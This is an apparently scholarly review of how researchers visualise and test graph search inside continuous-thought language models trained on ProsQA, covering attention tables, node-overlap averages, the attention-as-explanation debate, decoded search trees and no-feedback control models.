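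A fixed threshold would avoid the limit on numbers. It could be chosen on a separate set of graphs to best separate reached nodes from the rest. Another option is to outline as many nodes as the correct search has reached and count the matches. At step 2 of the example, that means outlining the five nodes with the highest overlaps and checking how many are among r, a, b, c and d. This tests only the ranking, since the number of outlined nodes comes from the correct search.

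The title has a related weakness because it always names a leader, even at step 0, when the search has reached neither candidate and any difference is noise. Printing both overlaps would show readers how large the lead is. The leader may also differ from the model's answer. Bauer acknowledges never having asked the model for an answer, and notes that the overlap determines the answer only if the model uses the thought to respond. That is likely but not certain, because the answer token can also attend to the prompt.

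The shading can be clear even when the information it shows has little influence on the computation. In *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite*, Ștefănescu (2026) read the frontier from the thoughts of the same kind of two-layer model with an AUC of 0.9979, which means that a random frontier node scored above a random other node 99.8% of the time. Yet editing a branch had no effect except at the final readout step.

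### Which search belongs in the top row

The top row fills only the frontier, so even a perfect run of the hand-built search would not match it. The informative nodes are the older ones, which are r, a and b at step 2 of the example. If they are shaded as deeply as c and d in the model's picture, the model matches the hand-built weights. If they are white, each thought holds only the newest nodes. Intermediate shading suggests a search that keeps old nodes at reduced strength.

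Two reference rows would make this visible, one for the frontier and one for the whole set. The blue outlines in the top row already show the whole set, but thin outlines are hard to compare with fill intensity.

The row for the whole set should also highlight the edges the search has already crossed. At step 2 of the example, the hand-built model attends to six edges, and the search has already crossed four of them.

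### What the published trace showed

Bauer reports that attention in the model's row was uneven between edges, even though the graph was highly symmetric. The node pppn (p3 in the example) also had some overlap with the thought, although the root could not reach it. At the end, the reachable candidate was still ahead of the unreachable one.

Uneven attention is compatible with the search, but it could have several causes. The model might attend more to certain tokens, or to edges at certain places in the prompt. It might also use the candidates, which it reads before the root, to attend more to the branch that leads to t. A single trace can't distinguish these explanations, but three small changes to the example would. Swapping the tokens of a and b, with everything else fixed, tests whether the choice of token matters. Reordering the edges in the prompt tests whether position matters. Making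 e the reachable candidate instead of t tests whether the bright branch changes with the question.

The overlap with p3 is harder to reconcile with the algorithm, under which it should be exactly zero. A search step adds the targets of edges, and no edge in the example leads into p3, so expansion can't have put p3 into the thought, even by following a wrong edge. The question doesn't mention p3 either, so copying the candidates wouldn't explain the overlap. Bauer suspects that p3's embedding resembles another node's, but lists a bug as another possibility.

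Writing the thought as a weighted sum of node embeddings could test the first suspicion on the same trace. Suppose b and p3 have embeddings of length 1 with an inner product of 0.3, and the thought is exactly the embedding of b. The overlaps are then 1 for b and 0.3 for p3, but solving for the weights gives 1 for b and 0 for p3. With more nodes, the weights come from a least-squares fit of the thought to all the node embeddings. Shading the nodes by these weights would remove overlap that comes only from similar embeddings. If p3 stayed orange, something else would have to explain it. The fit can still mislead if the thought also contains something the fit leaves out, such as a special token.

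The correct final title is the weakest of the three observations, because guessing between two candidates is right half the time and this model was already known to answer nearly every test question correctly. The earlier panels are more informative because they could have shown a search that reached t too early or never passed through its parents.

Odd colours may reflect an unfamiliar graph rather than how the model handles an ordinary question. Bauer's generated graphs differ from the training graphs, and ProsQA keeps the descendants of its two starting nodes apart, whereas a trap edge mixes them. Bauer later thought it would have been wiser to test graphs like the training ones first, and the results of the post's injection experiments varied widely between graphs of the same size. A fairer set of pictures would use randomly chosen ProsQA test questions and show the best, a typical and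 the worst match to the correct search.

### What a graph layout adds to other viewers

General tools for looking inside transformers show attention between tokens. In *ReasonGraph*, Li, Shareghi and Collier (2025) write that such tools, including BertViz and Transformers Interpret, give detailed views of attention and internal states, but focus on low-level behaviour and don't show the larger shape of the reasoning.

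Graph search illustrates the criticism well. An average ProsQA graph with 36 edges becomes a prompt of 114 tokens, and each of its 23 nodes appears in about three edges. In a token viewer, attention to one node's edges appears at several distant places in the prompt, and the reader has to work out which edges share a node and how far each is from the root. The graph layout combines all mentions of a node into one dot and puts connected nodes next to each other. This made the overlap with pppn stand out, because pppn was orange but had no path from the root.

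ReasonGraph also draws reasoning as a graph, but its nodes are steps in a model's written output, and its arrows show how the steps follow from or branch off one another. It supports six reasoning methods and more than 50 models. It builds the diagram by parsing formatted text, so it can't parse continuous thoughts, which contain no text.

Researchers have also built displays for CODI, a method that trains a model with continuous thoughts to imitate a teacher that writes out its steps. One dashboard runs a CODI version of GPT-2 on arithmetic word problems. For each thought, it lists the tokens that receive the most attention and the tokens that a vocabulary projection makes most probable. In most of its examples, every other thought attends to the numbers in a calculation and predicts the result. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied similar readings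 to CODI on tasks that repeat a polynomial calculation, where the correct intermediate values are known. Each value depends on the one before, so a list is enough to show the sequence, but a branching search needs two dimensions.

The CODI dashboard averages attention over all layers and heads. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so one head that put all its attention on a single token would add less than 0.007 to the average. Bauer's display uses only the second layer, where the hand-built model expands the search. This is workable because the model has just two layers and a known algorithm to compare with. The display leaves out the first layer, whose copying takes place within single arrows of the graph and is easier to see in an ordinary token map.

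## Attention and overlap averaged over many graphs

A single trace may look odd because of the graph's node labels or the order of its edges, and averaging over many graphs removes most of these effects. In May 2025, Zhu and colleagues averaged the attention and overlaps of their two-layer model over ProsQA test questions with solutions of three or four steps. These averages are the main evidence for their claim that the trained model runs a breadth-first search.

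### The model and its accuracy

The model trained for 300 epochs, 25 for each stage of the curriculum, with some examples from earlier stages mixed in. It reached near-perfect accuracy, while models with the same architecture reached about 75%, whether they wrote out their steps or answered immediately. A larger model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer reached only 83% with written steps.

Written steps are hard to learn here because the training solutions contain only the correct path. The model has to pick the right branch with its first word, before it has followed any branch to the end. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues call this global planning and contrast it with local search, which only requires finding the nodes one edge away. A model that can hold several branches at once needs only local search. The gap in accuracy fits this explanation, but it would also fit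 if the thoughts contained other useful information.

### Attention to four classes of edge

Zhu and colleagues sorted the edges of each graph into classes that change as the search advances. Take the graph r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c, b→d and m→n, with root r and answer d. When the model produces its second thought, the search has reached r, a and b, and the classes are:

| Class | Definition | Edges in the example |
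|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | the search has not reached the source | m→n |
| Reachable | the search has reached the source | r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c, b→d |
| Frontier | the source is on the frontier | a→c, b→c, b→d |
| Optimal | a frontier edge on the solution path | b→d |

Every optimal edge is also a frontier edge, and every frontier edge is also a reachable edge. "Not reachable" means not reachable yet, so at early steps this class includes edges that the search will cross later.

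An edge's score is the attention that its three tokens receive from the latest thought, added over all eight heads as in Bauer's display, so it can be as high as 8. These are the averages over the test set, with standard deviations:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.20 |
| Reachable | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 0.71 ± 0.92 | 0.38 ± 0.72 | 0.29 ± 0.66 |
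| Frontier | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 1.00 ± 0.96 | 0.67 ± 0.87 | 0.61 ± 0.95 |
| Optimal | 2.54 ± 1.03 | 1.72 ± 1.13 | 1.67 ± 1.20 | 2.23 ± 1.35 |

Step 1 is the attention that produces thought 1, so it comes from the root. The reachable and frontier rows are identical in that column because the root is the only node reached so far.

At every step, reachable edges get more attention than the others, as the hand-built search predicts. Their average falls from 2.12 to 0.29, but most of this fall is expected, because the hand-built model also divides a fixed amount of attention among more and more edges. If 18 edges (half of those in an average graph) were active at step 4, and all eight heads divided their attention equally among them, each edge would score 0.44.

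The rise in the top row is harder to explain. Under the hand-built weights, unreachable edges get almost no attention at any step, but here their average triples between steps 1 and 4. A reachable edge gets 53 times as much attention as an unreachable one at step 1, but only 2.4 times as much at step 4. With 18 unreachable edges at step 4, an average score of 0.12 adds up to 2.2 of the 8 units available, compared with 5.2 for 18 reachable edges. By then, the model may give more than a quarter of its edge attention to edges that a correct search would ignore.

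### Overlap with the nodes

Zhu and colleagues also computed the inner product of each thought with the embedding of every node, and drew histograms for the same four classes, now applied to nodes. At step i, a reachable node is at most i edges from the root, and a frontier node is exactly i edges away. To check that the result did not depend on one lucky training run, they trained the model three times with different random seeds. The table gives the range of the three averages:

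| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.37 to −0.25 | −0.26 to −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.02 | −0.27 to −0.23 |
| Reachable | 3.59 to 3.71 | 1.37 to 1.55 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| Frontier | 5.09 to 5.38 | 2.45 to 2.69 | 1.95 to 2.11 | 2.12 to 2.29 |
| Optimal | 6.41 to 6.84 | 4.67 to 5.11 | 5.44 to 6.43 | 8.98 to 9.58 |

The three runs agree closely, and the order of the classes is the same in every column. The values for unreachable nodes are near zero, as they should be. The differences between the other rows are much larger than those between runs, so the preference for frontier and optimal nodes is a stable result of this training method.

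### How far the model departs from equal weights

In the hand-built search, every reached node has the same weight, so the last three rows of the overlap table would be identical. In the trained model, thought 4 overlaps about four times as strongly with the average optimal node as with the average frontier node. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the weights differ because the curriculum trains the model to predict a node on the solution path at each step, and because older nodes may fade as the search moves on. In a later analysis of training, they add that nodes with more incoming edges gain weight.

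The averages also allow a rough estimate of how much older nodes fade. In thought 1, the root is the only reached node outside the frontier. Suppose it has two children, as Tom does in the ProsQA example. The average overlap is about 3.64 for all three nodes and about 5.20 for the two children, so the root's overlap is about 3 × 3.64 − 2 × 5.20 = 0.52. This is a tenth of a child's overlap, so the model has nearly dropped the root after one step. With three children, the root's overlap would be negative.

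Later thoughts follow the same pattern. If a quarter of the reached nodes are on the frontier at thought 4, the rest have an average overlap of about 0.06. Similarly, if a third of the reachable edges leave the frontier at step 4, the older edges receive an average attention of 0.13, about the same as edges the search has not reached. These estimates depend on class sizes that the tables do not give, and they assume that each average pools all edges or nodes in its class. But they suggest that the trained model is closer to a search that carries only the frontier than to one that carries the whole reachable set.

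On ProsQA, forgetting old nodes does not hurt the model's performance. The model is trained with one thought per solution step, so the correct candidate is always on the frontier when it answers.

Unequal weights don't contradict the theorem either, since it guarantees only that a suitable transformer exists. But *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) points out that unequal weights are risky, because a thought that collapses onto one frontier node too early loses the information that the next step needs.

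The model also favours the right branch as early as step 1, when the optimal edge averages 2.54 and all edges leaving the root average 2.12. If two edges leave the root, the other would average 1.70, a split of about 60 to 40. Breadth-first search would not favour one child of the root over another before exploring further, so the model must be using other information, perhaps a feature of the graph that correlates with the right branch, or the candidates named in the question.

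The prompt names the candidate answers, which could also explain the jump in overlap at the end. For questions with four-step solutions, the optimal node's overlap rises from about 6 to more than 9 in thought 4, where that node is the answer itself. If the model partly copies candidates into its thoughts, the wrong candidate's overlap should rise too, but this would not be visible in the table, which averages it with the other unreachable nodes. In a graph with 11 unreachable nodes, the average would still be −0.25 if the wrong candidate had an overlap of 3 and the other ten had about −0.6 each. A separate row for the wrong candidate would settle this, and that node matters most for the answer.

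### What the averages hide

The standard deviation is larger than the mean in nine of the sixteen cells of the attention table. An attention score can't be negative, so these classes must contain many low scores and a few high ones. At step 4, reachable edges have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.66, as they would if one edge in six scored about 1.8 and the rest scored zero. With scores like these, a drawing of one trace would show a few bright edges among many dark ones, even though the search had reached the sources of all of them. The uneven attention in Bauer's symmetric graph is therefore fairly ordinary for this kind of model.

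Some of the spread comes from differences between graphs, since an edge with few competitors gets a larger share. The rest comes from uneven attention within a graph, which can distinguish models that have the same average. Suppose two edges leave the frontier in every graph and all eight heads attend to them. If the model searches both branches and divides its attention equally, each edge scores 4 and the standard deviation is 0. If it follows a single path and attends to only one edge in each graph, the scores are 8 and 0, so the average is still 4 but the standard deviation is 4.

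The trained model appears to fall between these extremes. If four edges leave the frontier and one of them is optimal, the other three average 0.76 at step 2 and 0.34 at step 3. These values are well above the 0.03 and 0.08 for unreachable edges, so the model also attends to the other branches, though less as the search proceeds. At step 4 the same calculation gives 0.07, below the average for unreachable edges.

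Ștefănescu separated frontier nodes from other nodes almost perfectly in the same kind of model, which is better evidence that single thoughts hold several branches. If a model kept only one of three frontier nodes in each graph and treated the other two like unreached nodes, a random frontier node would outrank a random other node only about 67% of the time. The thoughts must therefore contain information about nearly every frontier node, even where that information is weak on average.

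### Training on random frontier nodes

The preference for optimal nodes could come from the curriculum, which uses the next node of the solution as the training target at every stage. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a variant called Coconut-BFS, which changes only the training target. At stage i, the target is a random node exactly i edges from the root, whether or not it lies on the solution path.

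The variant also reached near-perfect accuracy, and its overlaps looked much like those of the original model. It favoured optimal nodes although no intermediate target distinguished them from other nodes. The original model gave extra weight to frontier nodes off the solution path, although its intermediate targets never included them. Zhu and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

The training schedule may explain the first result. When the stage number exceeds the solution's length, the model trains on the final answer instead of an intermediate node. Solutions have at most four steps and each stage lasts 25 epochs, so about 200 of the 300 epochs mainly train the final answer. The error on that answer passes back through the thoughts and can teach the model to strengthen whatever leads to the correct candidate. The variant therefore shows that the preference does not require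 step-by-step targets, but it does not remove all training pressure towards the solution path.

Coconut-BFS controls only for the choice of intermediate targets. It still feeds its thoughts back, so it can't show whether the same averages would appear without that feedback.

### When a bright edge adds little

How much an edge adds to the next thought depends on its attention, its value vector and the feed-forward network, but the attention table and the edge colours in a display measure this amount by attention alone. In the hand-built search, attention is proportional to contribution because the value vectors of all edges have the same length, but training does not guarantee this.

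Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.8 to r→a and 0.2 to r→b. The value vector for r→a is 0.1 times the embedding of a, and the one for r→b is twice the embedding of b. The two embeddings have length one and are at right angles.

| | r→a | r→b |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Length of the value vector | 0.1 | 2 |
| Amount added | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Share of the added lengths | 17% | 83% |
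| Contribution weight | 4% | 96% |
| After a filter that removes amounts below 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

A display would draw r→a four times as strongly as r→b, but the head adds five times as much of b as of a. If the feed-forward network works like the filter in the hand-built model, it removes a entirely.

The fourth row follows the method of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, which measures the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. They applied it to BERT, an early Google language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token adds very little, because its value vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length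 was −0.69 for the separator token but only −0.06 for ordinary words, so weights are less misleading when they compare tokens of the same kind.

This matters for Zhu and colleagues' edge scores. Comparing closing edge tokens with each other is safer, since they all play the same part in the prompt. But the score also includes attention to the source and target tokens, whose value vectors may have quite different lengths, so two edges with equal scores might add different amounts.

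Length alone also misses direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply three factors:

contribution of token j = attention weight × (length of its value vector / length of the output) × cosine of the angle between the two.

The contributions sum to one, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the tokens it ranked highest or lowest in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Contribution weights were best at finding both the tokens whose removal does a lot of damage and those whose removal does almost none, and raw attention was worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained only 5.5% of the variance in contributions. Leaving out the first token, which attracts a lot of attention,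 raised this to 44.9%, and including direction raised it to 83.4%.

The measure is less suitable for a superposition, because it compares each part with the direction of the whole output. When the parts are at right angles, it squares their sizes, so a's share drops from 17% to 4% in the example. A faint branch of a search would look even fainter. For a graph display, a better measure would be the inner product of each edge's weighted value vector with the embedding of that edge's target. This gives 0.08 for a and 0.40 for b, and it measures how much of each node an edge adds.

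Attention sinks are tokens that receive much more attention than their contribution warrants. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats this mismatch as their defining property. The start marker in the hand-built search is a sink by design because its value vector is zero. Sinks in real models vary more. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In one group of models, the sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within an image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In some layers of Google's Gemma-4, comparable tokens had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing their contribution changed the output's direction a great deal.

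Even a small contribution can affect a model's predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector, the predictions became steadily worse. That vector tends to oppose those of the other tokens, and they think it cancels noise that builds up from many small attention weights.

For the graph model, edges that get more attention lead, on average, to nodes with more overlap, in roughly the same proportion. In the attention table, the average optimal edge gets 1.2, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.7 times as much attention as the average frontier edge at steps 1 to 4. The corresponding ratios for node overlaps in the thoughts that this attention helps produce are about 1.3, 1.9, 2.9 and 4.2. This is some reassurance, because such agreement would be unlikely if attention and contribution were as badly matched as in the example above. But it is a correlation between averages,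 so it can't show what one bright edge adds in one trace.

### Whether attention explains an answer

Even if an edge's attention matches its contribution, the model might still give the same answer if its attention were distributed differently. Researchers have argued since 2019 about what that possibility implies.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They first compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed, and found weak agreement. On film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On one set of newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1.

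Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that left the answer unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", which looks like a good reason for its verdict. They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. The two sets of weights can't both show which word was responsible. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, attention agreed much better with the gradient measure, with a correlation of about 0.65 on film reviews. A likely reason is that mixing spreads the same information over many positions. Transformers also mix information between positions, so the warning is relevant to them, although Jain and Wallace did not test any.

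In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's experiment had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide a correct explanation even if a second one exists.

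They proposed their own tests. In one, they fixed the attention to be uniform and retrained the model to see whether the task needed attention at all. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task could not settle the dispute. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 when the task was to predict a diabetes diagnosis from a patient's hospital discharge summary.

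In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned and 0.753 with weights from the original model. The original weights evidently carried useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. With these weights, the simpler network scored only 0.503. On records of patients with anaemia, however, it did as well with them as with the original weights.

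The uniform test would suit the graph model. Researchers could force the second layer to attend equally to all edge tokens and retrain the model. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the task would not require the selective attention to reachable edges shown in the attention table. If accuracy fell to about 75%, the level without any steps, the model would need that selective attention.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) later studied transformers directly in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained small two-layer models on strings of brackets that must close in the right order, with a limit on how deeply they nest. Like graph search, this task has a well-known algorithm, which keeps a stack of open brackets and requires the next closing bracket to match the one on top. One would therefore expect the model to attend to the last unmatched open bracket.

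Wen and colleagues proved that the task does not require this pattern. The effects of each matched pair of brackets only need to cancel out, and many attention patterns allow that. Even uniform attention can work, and models restricted to it scored above 99%. Ordinary training did not favour the expected pattern either. Models trained from 40 random starting points were all at least 97% accurate, but the average difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

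The graph model looks more regular, since its three training runs produced nearly the same average overlaps. But runs with similar averages can still attend differently on individual graphs, and Wen and colleagues compared attention on individual inputs. Their training runs agreed more closely when they fixed the first layer to pass on only the type and depth of each bracket, which reduced the average difference to 0.24. The graph model's first layer learns to copy each edge's source and target cleanly, which might constrain the second layer in a similar way. Wen and colleagues don't rule out that readable patterns can emerge, but they conclude that inspecting single components is not enough to show what a model does.

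Work on graph transformers, which take a graph's nodes as their tokens, suggests the same. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) averages attention over heads and multiplies the results across layers to trace how information moves between nodes. When the models could attend to any node, their attention usually did not follow the edges of the input graph. On some datasets, different versions of the model performed about equally well with quite different attention patterns. The models classified nodes, which may not require following paths. Still, the result means that attention does not automatically follow a graph's edges, which makes the clear preference for reachable edges in Zhu and colleagues' table more informative.

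*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the whole debate as a move from reading attention maps to changing the model and observing the effect. On this view, an attention map is a source of hypotheses. In the small graph above, the hypothesis would be that attention to b→d puts d into the second thought. If so, blocking that attention should remove d but leave c, because c also has an edge from a.

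## Search trees decoded from thoughts, and control models that show them too

Averages of attention and overlap suit a model that has one token for every node, but GPT-2 may split an invented word such as "lempus" into several. In December 2024, before Zhu and colleagues trained their two-layer model, Hao and colleagues drew GPT-2's search as a tree. They stopped the model partway through its thoughts, made it continue in words, and labelled each node with the probability of its name at that point.

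### Making the model continue in words

On ProsQA, a trained Coconut model normally produces six thoughts before it answers. Without changing the model's weights, Hao and colleagues varied the number of thoughts, k, from 0 to 6 by choosing when to insert the token that switches it back to words. The staged curriculum prepares the model to continue the solution in words from that point.

A solution might begin "Alex is a grimpus. Every grimpus is a rorpus." One thought replaces the first sentence, so the text should resume with "Every grimpus", which names a child of the root. After two thoughts it should resume with "Every rorpus", which names a grandchild. The next concept is therefore a node k edges from the root, and its probability serves as that node's value. Aswal and colleagues write the calculation as a product over the tokens in the name:

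value of a node after k thoughts = Π_i p(token i of the name | question, k thoughts, "Every", earlier tokens of the name).

If "lempus" had three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, its value would be 0.34.

In the example Hao and colleagues drew, Alex has four children: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest value, 0.33. After two, rorpus, a child of grimpus, had the highest, 0.87. The model solved the puzzle with two thoughts, but with one it wrote a path that ended at an irrelevant node. A GPT-2 model trained on written steps reached a dead end on the same puzzle and wrote an edge that isn't in the graph, "Every yumpus is a rempus".

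A greedy search would have stayed among the descendants of lempus. Hao and colleagues interpret the switch to a child of grimpus as a sign of something like breadth-first search, and the values as the model's estimates of how likely each node is to lead to the answer.

The drawing makes this interpretation look better supported than it is. The lines between the nodes come from the puzzle, and the two sets of values come from separate measurements, one after each thought. A model that did not use its thoughts and worked out the next word from the question each time could also give lempus the highest probability in one measurement and rorpus in the other. The value of 0.33 is ambiguous too. The thought may hold several branches that the model will later expand, or the model may be unsure which branch to name, and both would produce the same output probabilities.

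### Several candidates early, fewer later

Hao and colleagues also plotted three totals for every question in the test set: the value of the top candidate, the sum of the top two, and the sum of the top three. If the top three values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with wide gaps between them. If the values are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, the totals are nearly the same. The gaps were wide after the first thought and narrower after the second. They conclude that the model explores several branches at first and then concentrates on the promising ones.

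They also suggest that waiting helps because it lets the model choose between nodes closer to the ends of the graph, where the options are easier to judge. They compared each node's value with its height, meaning its distance from a node with no outgoing edges. (The text uses the shortest such distance, while a figure caption uses the longest.) Near the ends of the graph, nodes that lead to the answer had clearly higher values than nodes that do not, but the difference was less clear higher up.

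The construction of ProsQA suggests a simpler explanation for the clearest cases. The generator always picks a node with no outgoing edges as the correct candidate, so that candidate has height zero. The only node at height zero that leads to the answer is therefore the answer itself. The question names the answer but none of the other height-zero nodes, which are dead ends below the root. A model could tell the answer from the dead ends by checking which node the question names, without any search.

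### Belief charts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the thoughts without having the model generate text. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary, kept only the probabilities of nodes in the graph, and rescaled these to add up to one. They then sorted the nodes into four groups and plotted each group's share of the probability across the steps as a coloured band.

| Group | Meaning | Example: the search is at dax, dax leads to wug and zug, and wug leads to blicket, the answer |
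|---|---|---|
| Correct next | the node the solution visits next | wug |
| Wrong neighbour | a node one edge away that is off the solution path | zug |
| Target | the final answer | blicket |
| Other | the remaining nodes | any other concept in the puzzle |

A model that follows the solution step by step should give the largest share to the correct next node at each step and to the target only at the end. A GPT-2 model trained on written steps did this. In the fine-tuned Coconut model, the target had the largest share throughout. This difference held for solutions of three, four and five steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the Coconut model finds the answer in a single pass through its layers, then copies it from thought to thought. They used 300 validation questions for the Coconut model but only 50 for the written-steps model, which takes more compute to probe.

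The exceptions were 17 of the 500 test questions, which the model answered correctly with its thoughts but incorrectly without them. On those questions, the target's share was only about 25% to 35%, and nodes in the "other" group had about 70%. The thoughts may help the model answer these questions, although the chart does not show a step-by-step search there either.

The belief chart and the search tree can both be accurate about the same kind of model, because they consider different nodes. The belief chart includes the target at every step, while the tree at step k includes only nodes that are k edges from the root. If the solution has four steps, the target is not among the tree's candidates until step 4, so the tree can't show that the model favoured it all along.

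Rescaling can hide how small the node probabilities are. Aswal and colleagues applied the same kind of vocabulary projection to their own fine-tuned Coconut model. In their representative examples, the most probable token at every thought was the marker that introduces the answer, not a node name. A band that fills most of a belief chart may therefore represent a very small probability. Printing the nodes' total probability under each step would show readers when this happens.

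### The from-scratch model moves through the graph

The charts look different for the two-layer model trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that on four-step questions, the correct next node and its wrong neighbours had most of the probability at the intermediate thoughts, and the shares changed from step to step. When the model learned to write its steps before training with thoughts, the pattern was similar, with slightly more probability on the correct next node.

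The movement along the solution path comes partly from the training targets, which favour the solution's node at each step. The share of the wrong neighbours is more interesting, because they are never targets. It is consistent with a superposition, but also with a model that can't distinguish the right neighbour from the wrong ones, since giving some probability to each lowers its expected loss.

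The progression also depended on the model's depth. On three-step questions, it appeared in models with two and four layers, but in models with eight and twelve layers the target appeared early. These deeper models also started from random weights, so pretraining can't be the only reason the target appears early. More layers may let a model find the answer before its thoughts begin.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the progression over all of ProsQA in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*. They ran the same kind of two-layer model for six thoughts, recorded every node's probability at each step, and compared each node's distance from the root with the step at which it gained support. The rank correlation was 0.833, where 1 would mean that deeper nodes always gained support later. In their one detailed example, the leading nodes move outwards from the root during steps 1 to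 4, few new nodes enter during steps 3 to 5, and steps 4 to 6 mainly reorder candidates already present.

Extra thoughts change nothing in the hand-built search once it has finished, but in the trained model the leading candidate kept changing after the right answer had first taken the lead. Chen and colleagues report that later thoughts replaced a wrong leader with the right answer at a rate of 16.1% and replaced a right leader with a wrong answer at a rate of 15.6%, so the extra thoughts brought almost no net gain.

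The reversals are consistent with the earlier estimate that the trained model drops old nodes instead of keeping the whole reachable set. A fifth or sixth thought may also differ from what the model was trained on, which was solutions of three or four steps.

Chen and colleagues also changed the thoughts while the search was still advancing. They replaced one thought with the embedding of its most probable token, which keeps one node and discards everything else. The right answer then took much longer to emerge. As a control, they added a random vector that moved the thought just as far, and the progression was largely unaffected. The rest of the thought therefore matters to later steps, as we would expect if the thought were a superposition.

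The control matches the size of the change but not the information lost. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to every node's embedding, so it barely changes the overlaps. Removing only the other frontier nodes, or only the part of the thought that no node embedding accounts for, would show which discarded content the model needed.

### The same tree without feedback

None of these charts is compared with one from a matched control model that does not feed its thoughts back. Aswal and colleagues made that comparison for the search tree in June 2026. They trained GPT-2 in several ways on ProsQA and applied Hao and colleagues' probe to every version.

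| Model | Feeds thoughts back? | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | yes | staged curriculum | 98.0% |
| Pause-as-thought | no | same staged curriculum | 95.4% |
| Perturbed Coconut | yes | 30% of training steps come from another stage | 96.0% |
| CODI | yes | imitates a teacher that writes its steps | 80.0% |
| Written steps | no | full written solutions | 79.0% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | no | none on this task | 2.4% |

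Pause-as-thought is the key comparison. It has as many thought positions as Coconut, but each position receives a learned vector that doesn't depend on the question. The model can still attend to the question at those positions and process it through twelve layers, but it can't use the final result at one position as the input to the next, which is the step that is supposed to move the search outwards.

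Hao and colleagues had already trained such a model in 2024. It reached 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut, and they suggested that computing capacity might not be the bottleneck on this task. They did not publish a search tree for that model.

Aswal and colleagues used only questions with at least two candidates at the depth being measured. This left 461 questions after one thought, 486 after two, 439 after three and 182 after four. Only 26 remained after five thoughts, so they left out later steps. For each model they measured how often the most probable candidate led to the answer, and how spread out the probability was. They measured the spread as normalised entropy, which is 1 when all candidates are equally probable and 0 when one has all the probability. With two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47.

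| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause-as-thought | Perturbed Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1%, spread 0.47 | 64.9%, spread 0.51 | 90.7%, spread 0.46 |
| 2 | 63.2%, spread 0.48 | 71.6%, spread 0.48 | 89.1%, spread 0.32 |
| 3 | 85.2%, spread 0.26 | 88.6%, spread 0.23 | 86.6%, spread 0.37 |
| 4 | 92.9%, spread 0.14 | 97.3%, spread 0.13 | 70.9%, spread 0.38 |

In GPT-2, Coconut shows the expected pattern, with several candidates early and a confident, usually correct choice later. Pause-as-thought, which has no feedback, shows this pattern at least as clearly. Perturbed Coconut, which keeps the feedback but changes the curriculum, loses the pattern, starting out confident and getting worse with depth.

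This makes sense given the curriculum. At stage k, the first concept after the thoughts is the solution's node at depth k, which is also the node the probe is meant to detect. Training on these stages therefore pushes any model that learns from them to make that node probable, whatever happens inside its thoughts.

The untrained model shows how much the probe itself can contribute. Before any thoughts, its most probable candidate led to the answer 81.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Coconut. GPT-2 was not trained on this task, but it tends to repeat patterns in a text. A child that leads to the answer must have an outgoing edge, so the puzzle contains a sentence that begins with "Every" and that child's name, while a dead end has no such sentence. Copying a word that has already followed "Every" is probably enough to beat a random choice.

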